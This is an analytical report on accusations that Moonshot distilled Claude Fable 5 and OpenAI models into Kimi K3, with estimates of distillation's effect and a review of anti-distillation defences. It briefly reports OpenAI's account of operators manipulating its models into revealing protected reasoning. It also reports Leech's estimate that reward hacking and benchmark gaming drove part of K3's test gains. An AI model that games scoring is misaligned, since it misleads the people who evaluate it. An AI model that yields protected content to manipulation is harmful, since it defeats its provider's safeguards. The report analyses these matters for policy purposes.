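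In the same post, Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*. The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. Both accusations may be true, but the more the banned chips contributed to K3's quality, the less of that quality is due to training on Fable's answers.

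Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop before publication. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that one of its employees, Randy Xian, responded with a joke on X. Xian wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS."

China's Ministry of Commerce also pointed to the short interval between the American and Chinese releases. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry says that the American accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies distil Chinese models. Nvidia's use of Chinese models as teachers gives the second claim some support, but it is not evidence of what Moonshot did.

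Xian's timeline leaves out Fable's first launch. Anthropic made the model generally available on 9 June, then withdrew it after a Commerce Department order three days later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5, and Anthropic disables it worldwide |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 16 July | Moonshot makes K3 available through its own service |
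| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot |
| Late July | Moonshot releases K3's weights |

Xian dates K3's launch a day earlier than CSET and Interconnects do. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* dates the weights' release to the same week as 24 July, while Moonshot had promised them for 27 July.

### What Moonshot could have done in the time

Fable was on sale for about 18 days before K3's launch, three in June and fifteen in July. At the rate Anthropic alleges for Alibaba, a company could collect about 11.5 million exchanges in that time. It could collect as many exchanges as R1's fine-tuning dataset had examples in a day and a quarter. Exchanges are not finished examples, and a new model's outputs still need filtering, but a company could not credibly argue that it lacked time to collect the data.

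Training takes longer than collecting answers. If Moonshot had collected answers during Fable's three days in June, it would have had almost five weeks to train on them before K3's launch. But it would have had to be ready to collect them on the first day. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours suggests that a company with a working collection system could do this, and Kratsios claims that Moonshot had such a system. Answers collected in July could have been used only in the last stages of training.

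Moonshot can't have built all of K3 in this period. K3's pre-training must have been complete or nearly complete before Anthropic launched Fable. A former ByteDance researcher thought that ByteDance, a much larger company than Moonshot, needed about six months for each full round of training. Xian is therefore right that nobody trains a new frontier model in 15 days. But Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable "for the development" of K3, which could refer to a single late stage of fine-tuning.

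A late training stage can make a large difference, as the cold-start examples did for DeepSeek's base model, but that model had no earlier training in reasoning. By June 2026, Moonshot had presumably already post-trained K3 on other material, which may have included answers from older Claude models if Anthropic's February accusation is correct. Any further gain from Fable's answers could therefore be much smaller than the gain from adding traces to a raw base model.

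### The case that distillation mattered little

Several AI experts rejected the charge within a day. Shen reports that they called it "political" and "reckless", noted the lack of justification, and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. The copyright point concerns only whether distillation is theft, because Moonshot could have relied heavily on Fable without infringing any copyright.

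Nathan Lambert argues in the Interconnects essay *Kimi K3* that if forbidden distillation contributed to K3, it did so "at most to a relatively small degree". Lambert, who was writing the weekend after K3's launch, thinks Moonshot is solving many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic with far less money and computing power.

His best evidence is K3's design. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them (16 of 896) for each token. Moonshot also changed how information passes along a text and between the layers of the network. The company says these changes, together with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. If so, K3 could reach a given level of performance with about 40% of the computing power K2's design would have needed.

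Fable's answers can't explain those design choices, because Moonshot had to settle the architecture before pre-training, long before Anthropic released Fable. One of the choices, Kimi Delta Attention, is similar to a method published in late 2024. However, the efficiency figure comes from Moonshot itself, which attributes part of the gain to "refined training and data recipes". Those refinements could have included data from closed models.

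Lambert also writes that the small role of distillation "should be clear looking at this model". This is less convincing, because both sides are trying to explain the model's quality. K3 did well in agentic office work and came first in a public ranking for front-end coding, ahead of Fable. But Anthropic says Moonshot targeted agentic skills and coding when it took Claude's outputs. Beating the teacher on one test doesn't rule out distillation either, since a student can outperform its teacher, as Lambert himself notes. He had also met some of K3's developers in China and come away impressed, which gave him first-hand knowledge but may have made him more sympathetic.

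The NSA, CISA and the FBI reached the opposite conclusion in September. They write that Moonshot trained K3 on "significant Claude Fable 5 data" that it had extracted, and used GPT-4o outputs in training Kimi K2. "Significant" could describe the amount of data or its effect, and the agencies give no figure for either. They also don't say whether Moonshot took the data in June, in July before the launch, or between the launch and the release of the weights. They are more specific about K3 than Kratsios was only in saying that the data went into training. Perhaps they have evidence for this that they can't publish.

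### OpenAI's charge against Moonshot

OpenAI made a separate accusation on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that operators manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking its encryption or getting into stored conversations. This reasoning is the kind of output that labs trying to catch up have the strongest motive to obtain.

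*OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first saw a low level of activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. It says the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when it stopped the operation. OpenAI isn't sure that all the activity was related, but says that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster".

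OpenAI did not say how large that cluster was, and it gave no technical evidence for the attribution. It told Johnson that it was withholding more information for security reasons. It describes the campaign cautiously, calling the activity "consistent with" adversarial distillation. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports it more simply as an accusation that Moonshot used large-scale distillation to improve its own models.

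The 16,000 prompts average only four per user and are far fewer than the millions of exchanges in Anthropic's disclosures. They could still be harmful. If most of them yielded a usable trace, they would outnumber the few thousand examples in R1's cold-start data. A method that exposes real reasoning could also be much more useful per exchange than asking a model to make up an explanation afterwards.

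These prompts are a poor explanation of K3 because they peaked more than a week after Moonshot launched the model, and at most a few days before it released the weights. Moonshot could have used traces from early July for K3, but activity was still low then. It could have used the later traces for a successor. OpenAI has not publicly connected the traces to any model.

### Evidence of benefit

The effort companies put into getting outputs is some evidence that the outputs help. Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba would hardly have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs they thought were useless. But the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies keep the cost down by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. If outputs are cheap enough, a company would collect them for even a small gain. Developers short of chips might also use a closed model for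 routine data work that their own models could do, just to save computing power.

K3's weights are public, so Anthropic could check whether Moonshot trained it on Fable's answers, using the same method OpenAI could use on R1. It could measure K3's loss on answers Fable sent to suspected Moonshot accounts before 16 July and compare it with the loss on similar answers sent to the same accounts in August, which K3 can't have seen. The result still wouldn't show how much the training helped.

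Only Moonshot can measure how much Fable's answers added to K3's scores. The best test would be to repeat K3's post-training without those answers, but that would be expensive. Moonshot could more cheaply test a version of K3 saved before 9 June. If that version scored nearly as high as the finished K3, Fable's answers can't have added much. If it scored far lower, either Fable's answers or Moonshot's later reinforcement learning could explain the difference.

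## How much of the catch-up distillation explains

Nobody has measured how much distillation narrows the gap between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a company reach a given level of capability with several times less computing power. That may narrow the gap by a few months, but converting computing power to months relies on uncertain figures.

### The missing experiment

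The cleanest test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS explains that no outsider can do this because it would require the developer's baseline model, its private training data and the distilled data, which is spread across several American hosts. Even then, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The result would also depend on what replaced the distilled data. If nothing did, the experiment would overstate the effect of distillation, because a developer without a closed teacher would instead hire experts, use an open-weight teacher or do more reinforcement learning.

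Comparing a single pair of runs could also miss benefits from earlier models. CNAS describes a cycle in which supervised fine-tuning on better examples lets a model solve more problems during reinforcement learning, and its improved answers then help pre-train the next model. If older Kimi models learned from Claude and then generated training data for Kimi K3, removing Claude's answers from K3's training would still leave some of Claude's influence.

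The results of any one experiment would also go out of date quickly, because developers keep finding new uses for a teacher model. CNAS points out that a closed model's value as a grader probably differs a lot between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and problems that take 10 million.

### What benchmark scores can't settle

Distillation might leave a pattern in benchmark scores. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing real software, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. This could be because coding skills are easier to distil. But the scores would look the same if a company with limited resources concentrated on coding because its customers paid for it.

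scaling01 tried to find out when large-scale distillation began by looking for a sudden acceleration. On the Artificial Analysis index, leading Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, despite having fewer chips. But scaling01 doesn't consider this a good estimate. Catching up may simply be easier than leading, and companies can train directly for the skills that a well-known index tests. The comparison also covers only the two fastest-improving Chinese companies.

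Epoch AI looked at spending instead. A company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take up a larger share of its research computing. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's does not. Even a clear result would not have separated the effect of distillation from other ways of learning from the leaders, because a company can also run fewer experiments if it reads their papers or hires their staff.

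Theft is another possible cause of catch-up. Toner told the Senate that an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and that in 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. She didn't say that any of the stolen material reached the companies accused of distillation, but if it did, it could have raised their scores much as distillation could.

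### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay starts from the fact that followers have much less computing power than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on their models' outputs. Epoch AI doubts that inventing or copying methods favours followers much, because the leaders also have excellent researchers and can copy the followers' methods in return. Distillation does favour followers, because the leader has already paid to develop the model whose outputs they train on.

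Part of the evidence comes from the small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Epoch AI found that distillation reduced the pre-training compute these models needed to reach their scores, by a factor of several on GPQA Diamond and by orders of magnitude on MATH. This difference suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide to how much distillation helps. Some of the gain came from teaching the models to reason at length, a gain each developer can make only once. The leading developers among those catching up already have reasoning models, so they should gain less from a new teacher model.

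For a broader measure, Epoch AI used Ai2's Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on about a sixth as many tokens. Ai2 used distillation along with other techniques, so distillation accounts for at most that sixfold reduction.

The last piece of evidence is OpenAI's "mini" models, which OpenAI distils from its larger ones. Their speed suggests they may have several times fewer parameters. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The difference is clearer on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5 mini 145.6, while GPT-5.4 mini is 7.4 points behind GPT-5.4. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), those gaps equal about four and six months. OpenAI can also use the larger model's full probabilities, which followers can't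 get.

These examples variously measure savings in pre-training compute, training tokens and parameters, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they are hard to compare. It concludes only "weakly" that distillation can reduce the computing power needed several times over, and doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. With a threefold saving, a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would perform like one with three tenths without distillation.

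The advantage over the leaders is probably smaller than these comparisons suggest, because the leaders distil too. Interconnects reports that frontier companies keep some models in-house to generate training data. scaling01 thinks Claude Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Claude Mythos Preview. Distillation helps followers catch up only to the extent that it saves them more than it saves the leaders.

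Epoch AI's database also allows a rough check on full-sized models. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 scored 142.2 on the ECI, almost the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about an eighth as much computing power to train as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Based on Epoch AI's best guess for the pace of general progress in training methods, three months of progress might explain a factor of 1.8, which leaves a factor of about 4.6 to explain.

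Distillation could explain some of this, but American companies also differ widely in efficiency. By the same database's more speculative estimates, GPT-5 scored higher than xAI's Grok 4 with about an eighth of the computing power, and came out only a month later. The remaining gap between R1 and Claude could also come from engineering or from what each company chose to optimise.

### From computing power to months

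To convert a saving into time, one needs to know how fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. If the frontier's effective compute grows g-fold a year, it grows by a factor of g^(m/12) in m months. A k-fold saving is therefore worth the number of months in which the frontier grows k-fold:

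m = 12 ln k / ln g

Epoch AI currently estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. Its best guess for software progress, meaning better algorithms and data, is another tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Multiplying these gives a g of 50, with a range from 10 to 250. The table illustrates what these values would imply, assuming a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power.

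| | g = 10 | g = 50 | g = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a twofold saving | 3.6 months | 2.1 months | 1.5 months |
| Value of a threefold saving | 5.7 months | 3.4 months | 2.4 months |
| Value of a fivefold saving | 8.4 months | 4.9 months | 3.5 months |
| Lag from a tenfold shortage alone | 12.0 months | 7.1 months | 5.0 months |
| Total saving implied by a four-month lag | 4.6-fold | 2.7-fold | 1.6-fold |
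| Total saving implied by a six-month lag | 3.2-fold | 1.4-fold | None |

In the middle column, a tenfold shortage would put a follower about seven months behind. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. Followers would need a combined 2.7-fold saving to account for the difference. A threefold saving from distillation alone would be enough, as would a 1.6-fold saving from distillation combined with a 1.7-fold saving from everything else.

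The answer depends heavily on how the lag is defined. Epoch AI's stricter definition gave six months, which would require a saving of only 1.4-fold. At a lag of seven months, the average for Chinese models since 2023, distillation would have almost nothing left to explain.

The value of g is at least as uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that put software progress at roughly three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its far higher figure on models that reached a capability level with less training compute than any earlier model. Some of those models may be distilled.

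The calculation is partly circular because estimates of software progress can count distillation as progress. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If savings like this inflate g, the true g for the frontier is lower and each saving corresponds to more months. The fivefold growth in training compute is also an average since 2020. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in compute, which would also point to a lower g.

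The tenfold shortage is also uncertain. It comes from comparing total spending in 2025, which may not match the difference in training-run size, and it leaves out larger companies such as Alibaba. It may also be out of date. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the shortage were now twentyfold, a four-month lag would imply a total saving of 5.4-fold at g = 50.

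Finally, the formula treats a saving as equally useful for every skill and model size. The very different results of DeepSeek's Qwen students on MATH and GPQA Diamond are good evidence against that.

### Central or shrinking?

Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February 2026 that distillation can produce massive gains in a skill for which a company has no full training process of its own. But he didn't consider it a crucial factor in what Chinese companies achieve in post-training, and he doubted that anyone could easily express its benefit as a number of months.

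By the summer, Lambert thought the effect was shrinking. Before companies scaled up reinforcement learning, much more of a model's improvement over its base came from SFT, so a good source of SFT examples mattered more. Now more of the improvement comes from training the model on its own attempts. Beren Millidge's *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) makes the same argument.

However, distillation doesn't necessarily matter less as its share shrinks. If reinforcement learning can't start in a new field without some worked solutions, a small number of Claude's answers could produce a large later gain. CNAS describes a similar cycle. How much distillation matters then depends on whether the follower could have got those first solutions elsewhere, and at what cost.

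CNAS considers distillation central to the catch-up, mainly on the evidence of how much effort Chinese companies put into it. If distillation weren't paying off for such capable companies in such a competitive market, CNAS writes, "it would be a remarkable strategic error." But even a modest benefit could justify the effort. As Interconnects explains, companies short of chips may have more money than they can spend on computing power, and buying outputs from an American model is an indirect way to use American chips.

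CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance researcher, who said that distillation was widespread. Both remarks suggest heavy use, but Zhang also thought that too much time had gone into distillation, which hardly supports the idea that it was the main source of progress. CNAS's other evidence includes Epoch AI's measurements, so the CNAS and Epoch AI assessments are not independent. Epoch AI drew the more cautious conclusion from those measurements.

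The NSA, CISA and FBI go further than CNAS and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, but they don't estimate the gain from it. Toner's view is closer to Lambert's, and considers several other factors at least as important as distillation, including real innovation by Chinese researchers.

Lambert and Toner have the better case so far. Even if Epoch AI's several-fold saving is right, a follower still has to pre-train a strong model and run its own reinforcement learning to make use of it. But distillation could still save a follower two or three months without being the main factor, and that would be a large part of a four-month lag.

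### Kimi K3 and the trend line

Kimi K3 did not score well above the trend for Chinese models, as it should have if Claude Fable 5's answers had given it a large boost. The table gives Epoch AI's ECI scores for Moonshot's recent models and scaling01's preliminary estimate for K3.

| Model | Release | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 |
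| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 155.5 |

Moonshot released these models about twelve weeks apart, and each step was only slightly larger than the one before. K3's score was on the existing Chinese trend line. It was about five months behind the American frontier, within the four-to-fourteen-month range that Epoch AI found for Chinese models since 2023.

K3 is also almost three times the size of the first K2 model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The extra size should have raised its score even without better data. A special contribution from Fable is therefore needed to explain less of the score, though the scores are uncertain by a few points either way.

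The trend is much weaker evidence about distillation in general. If Moonshot had been training on Claude's outputs all along, the gains would already be part of the trend, and K3 would fall on the line whether distillation supplied a tenth of Moonshot's progress or half of it.

Some observers saw a bigger jump. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* put the new gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that K3 was about a month and a half behind, compared with almost three months on the trend. That index therefore shows some extra catch-up that distillation might explain, even if the ECI shows little.

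The researcher Gavin Leech guessed how much different factors contributed to what he called K3's "outsized benchmark gains". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* reproduces Leech's guesses in full.

| Source of the gains | Share |
|---|---|
| Tuning for benchmarks | 25% |
| Tuning for common uses, and shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a test scores answers) | 20% |
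| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Underlying ability that carries over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |
| New methods that Western frontier models don't already have | 10% |

The 15% is a share of K3's unusually large gains on tests, so it doesn't mean that 15% of K3's ability came from Claude. If we leave out benchmark tuning and cheating, which add little real ability, distillation accounts for 15 of the remaining 55 points, or 27%. Leech gave no method for any of these numbers.

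His breakdown is more useful for showing what kind of distillation he has in mind. He attributes only 3 of the 15 points to imitating Claude's outputs, 5 to Moonshot's own synthetic data graded by frontier models, and 7 to having frontier models pick the best of several answers. Lambert thinks closed models matter little as graders during reinforcement learning, partly because of the cost. But Moonshot would need far fewer requests to select SFT examples with a judge, so he and Lambert could both be right.

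Leech may have given Moonshot's engineers too little credit. He excluded one of their systems because it saves computing power without directly adding capability. A commenter objected that such savings are capability gains, and Mowshowitz agreed, since a company can use the saved computing power to train a larger model.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had recently joined OpenAI, also rejected the idea that distillation could explain away K3's performance. His view carries some weight because his employer competes with Moonshot. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese models advance simply by distillation. K3 had just come first in Arena's coding ranking, but a high ranking alone can't show where a model's skills came from.

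### Better on tests than in use

Distillation may narrow the gap in benchmark scores more than the gap in usefulness. Developers choose the prompts they send to the teacher, and they have good reason to pick ones that resemble well-known tests. The student then improves most on the tasks those prompts cover. Imitation also works less well for factual knowledge and long tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tests that require a lot of recall.

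K3's results fit this description. Moonshot published 35 benchmark scores, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic skills, and none tested work with long texts or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. K3's result on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, implied an ECI score of 158.3. Its preliminary ECI score, from a broader set of tests, was 2.8 points lower, which is more than two months of progress at the frontier's pace.

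In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) writes that K3 has some brittleness that "smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'", meaning tuning a model for benchmarks at the expense of its wider abilities. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and not neutral, but several users quoted by Mowshowitz had a similar impression. One said that K3 usually got only 70 to 90% of the way to what he needed. Another disagreed and called it the first Chinese model that belonged where the benchmarks placed it. Ball found it about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which would put it roughly four to six months behind, similar to the ECI estimate.

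This evidence doesn't prove that distillation made K3 brittle, because reinforcement learning on tasks that resemble benchmarks can have the same effect without a teacher model. Even the White House has described the benefit of distillation cautiously. In April, Michael Kratsios said that it lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If these models match American ones less closely than they appear to, estimates based on benchmarks overstate how much distillation helps with long or unfamiliar work.

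## How companies and governments try to cut off the outputs

Companies can make distillation slower and more expensive while their frontier models stay on sale, but they probably can't stop it, because a student model can learn from the same good answers that customers pay for. Most defences withhold or spoil part of the answer, which also makes it less useful to ordinary users. The American government has mostly offered information and advice, and its harsher proposals would not necessarily block access to the models.

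### Hiding the reasoning

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes how providers have cut back what their APIs return. Many now restrict token probabilities, which were widely available in the early years, and OpenAI and Anthropic summarise reasoning traces.

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested how much a student model gains from a teacher's reasoning. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Before fine-tuning, the model solved less than 1% of the test problems. Training on questions and final answers alone raised this to 3.4%. Training on reasoning traces raised it to 51.8% with Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the teacher, 53.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.8% with GPT-5.4 mini.

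The student model learned less from summaries than from full traces, but generally more than from answers alone. Allouah and colleagues call the gain "nontrivial" and show its size only in a chart. A provider that publishes summaries therefore still releases some useful training data.

The traces added much less on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Training on bare answers raised the student's score from 1.0% to 11.3%, and training on traces raised it to between 12.1% and 16.3%. Other experiments with small students suggest that a model this small may be unable to follow the harder solutions. The GSM8K result shows that hiding traces can matter a great deal, but we can't infer from it how much a model like Kimi K3 would lose.

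*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested a harsher defence that removes the working and returns only the final answer. The teacher was an open-weight Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, and the student was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 10,000 of its answers. Without the working, the student scored 31.4% on competition maths instead of 67.8%. Its score for writing short programs did not fall, perhaps because the code itself shows how to solve the problem. If this holds for larger programs, hiding the reasoning does little to protect coding skill, one of the skills that Chinese companies allegedly targeted most.

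In the same test, the teacher's maths score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which Jiang takes as the harm to ordinary users. The drop is odd because the teacher writes its full solution before the defence deletes the working, and deleting it shouldn't make a right answer wrong. The deletion step may have lost or garbled many of the answers. If so, the student was also learning from bad data, and hiding the working may hinder the student less than the experiment suggests.

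Commercial providers hide the model's reasoning trace but not its answer, so users get the same accuracy without the explanation. The loss matters to programmers who want to know why an agent went wrong, and to anyone who has to check the result. Providers also can't withhold the working when a customer asks for it, because a maths tutor, for example, is of little use if it gives only final answers.

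### Keeping distillers out

OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in China, and American developers and cloud companies check the identity of new customers. Users there still get access through resellers and masked accounts, and CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude had recorded more than 50,000 transactions. Many people use these resellers for ordinary coding or translation rather than distillation, and shutting the resellers down would cut them off too. Stricter identity checks would mean more paperwork for honest customers everywhere.

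Providers also monitor accounts after customers open them. They can examine the prompts, the customer's identity, the origin of the requests and changes in usage over time. But the campaign that Anthropic blames on Alibaba lasted more than six weeks, and a company working at that pace could collect a useful dataset within days. Providers would have to detect such campaigns much faster to prevent this.

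Faster detection would probably mean more false alarms. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and distillers run 25,000 of them, about the number Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 22,500 distillers and almost 100,000 ordinary customers. Researchers who test models are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because they also send thousands of similar prompts.

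The developer of a model may not see the traffic. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, for example, and Amazon promises not to share their prompts or the model's answers with the developer. CNAS points out that when a company spreads its requests over several hosts, each host sees only part of the pattern. Giving developers full access to the cloud companies' records would help them detect distillation, but it would reduce the privacy that business customers pay for.

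### Answers that teach badly

A provider could instead give distillers access but make the answers poor training material. The table gives results for the strongest version of each method Jiang tried, with the teacher's scores converted from the proportional losses Jiang reports.

| Change to the answers | Student's maths | Student's coding | Teacher's maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
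| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| Deliberate errors in 30% of answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |

All three lowered the teacher's maths scores more than the student's. Deliberate errors reduced the teacher's score by 18 points for ordinary users and the student's by about one, although they also made the student somewhat worse at conversation. This fits Guha and colleagues' earlier finding that checking a teacher's answers before training on them makes little difference.

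However, the student in this experiment was already a capable model, and Jiang's results table does not include its scores before training. If the student had little to learn from this teacher, no defence could have made much difference.

More sophisticated methods change how the teacher picks its tokens. Allouah and colleagues treat this as a game. The provider wants its outputs to help a student as little as possible, but they must stay close to what the model would normally write. For a given measure of usefulness, the provider's best choice is

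r(y) ∝ p(y) · e^(−λv(y))

Here p(y) is the teacher's normal probability for an output y, and r(y) is the probability after the change. v(y) measures how much the output would help a student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The more an output would help a student, the more the defence lowers its probability.

Antidistillation sampling (ADS), a method from 2025, approximately follows this rule. It uses a small stand-in student to estimate how far training on each possible token would improve that student, which takes a lot of computing. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, v(y) = log p(y) − log s(y), where s is the stand-in's own probability. An output then counts as useful if the teacher finds it much more likely than the stand-in does. Putting this into the formula gives

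r(y) ∝ p(y)^(1−λ) · s(y)^λ

This method is called Product-of-Experts (PoE). Suppose the teacher gives a clever next step a probability of 0.60 and an ordinary one 0.40, while the stand-in gives them 0.05 and 0.95. With λ at 0.65, the value used for GSM8K, the probability of the clever step falls to about 0.15.

The table shows both methods' results on GSM8K. The teacher was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. An "adaptive" student is trained with more weight on the examples that seem most useful, while an ordinary one is trained with equal weight on all of them.

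| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

ADS looks impressive against an ordinary student, but with an adaptive one it lowered the teacher's and the student's scores by about five points each and nearly tripled the time needed to produce an answer. PoE lowered the teacher's score by about six points and the student's by about seven. A company that sells access to its model would probably not accept that tradeoff, especially since its competitors could leave their own models unchanged.

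ADS can also damage the text that users read. Some of its traces broke down into repetitions of one meaningless word, while PoE's traces were easier to follow. ADS needs careful tuning too. When Allouah and colleagues switched to a smaller stand-in and kept the same strength, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%.

Libon and colleagues argue that a defence's strength can't be judged without specifying how many requests the attacker can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the provider's interface accepts and returns. Under the original assumptions, ADS cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Against a slightly stronger attacker, the student's loss shrank to a few percent at some settings. They worry that policymakers and companies will rely on protection that works only against the weakest attackers.

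### Rewriting the traces

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues report much better results in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026). They have a second model rewrite each trace so that the answer stays correct but the reasoning is poor training material. On GSM8K, this cut the accuracy of a small Llama student from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. The researchers tried two ways of recovering the traces' lost training value, but neither helped the students.

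Allouah and colleagues found that the median length of the GSM8K traces the group had released had fallen from 240 words to two, which explained why student models learned so little from them. The method had apparently removed most of the reasoning, so it was closer to hiding traces than to disguising them, and users would lose the explanation just as they do when traces are hidden.

The teacher's improvement probably wouldn't carry over to a frontier company either. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did the rewriting and corrected some mistakes made by a much smaller teacher, but a company defending its best model has no stronger model to correct it.

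All of these experiments used small models, and most tested only maths. None tested long agentic tasks, in which one altered step could ruin an ordinary customer's work. Libon and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt any claim of strong protection until someone has tested it against a determined attacker.

### Marking outputs so that copying shows

A watermark could help a provider prove that a student model trained on its outputs, though it doesn't stop the student from learning from them. Ma and colleagues hid an arbitrary association between two phrases in 10% of a teacher's traces. To test whether a model had trained on those traces, they gave it the first phrase and checked whether it produced the second.

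With 20 test questions, the method identified a student trained on the marked traces at least 99% of the time and wrongly flagged a model that hadn't been trained on them at most 2% of the time. With five questions, it produced no false positives but identified one of the three students only 55% of the time. An older method that swaps in synonyms produced false positives in more than three quarters of trials. The marked teacher was slightly more accurate than the unmarked one, so the main drawback for users would be some irrelevant text in their answers.

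This could help settle disputes like the one over R1, because anyone can query a model whose weights are public. But the student models in these tests had learned from only one teacher model. A lab trying to catch up would mix the marked text with a lot of other data and then do extensive reinforcement learning, and either step might erase the mark.

The accused company could also say it picked up the text from web pages, as DeepSeek says of the OpenAI answers in its pre-training data. A provider could partly answer this by putting a unique mark in the text it sends to each suspected account.

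### Contracts, sanctions and official advice

A provider's terms of service give it grounds to ban distillers' accounts or sue. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials may also be wire fraud and may violate the American law against computer hacking. But the people responsible are often abroad. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

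The White House issued a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. Axios notes that this was a few weeks before a planned trip by President Trump to Beijing. The White House said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, and promised to share information with the companies and help them coordinate their defences. The legal publication Lawfare welcomed the quick response but called the promised actions underwhelming.

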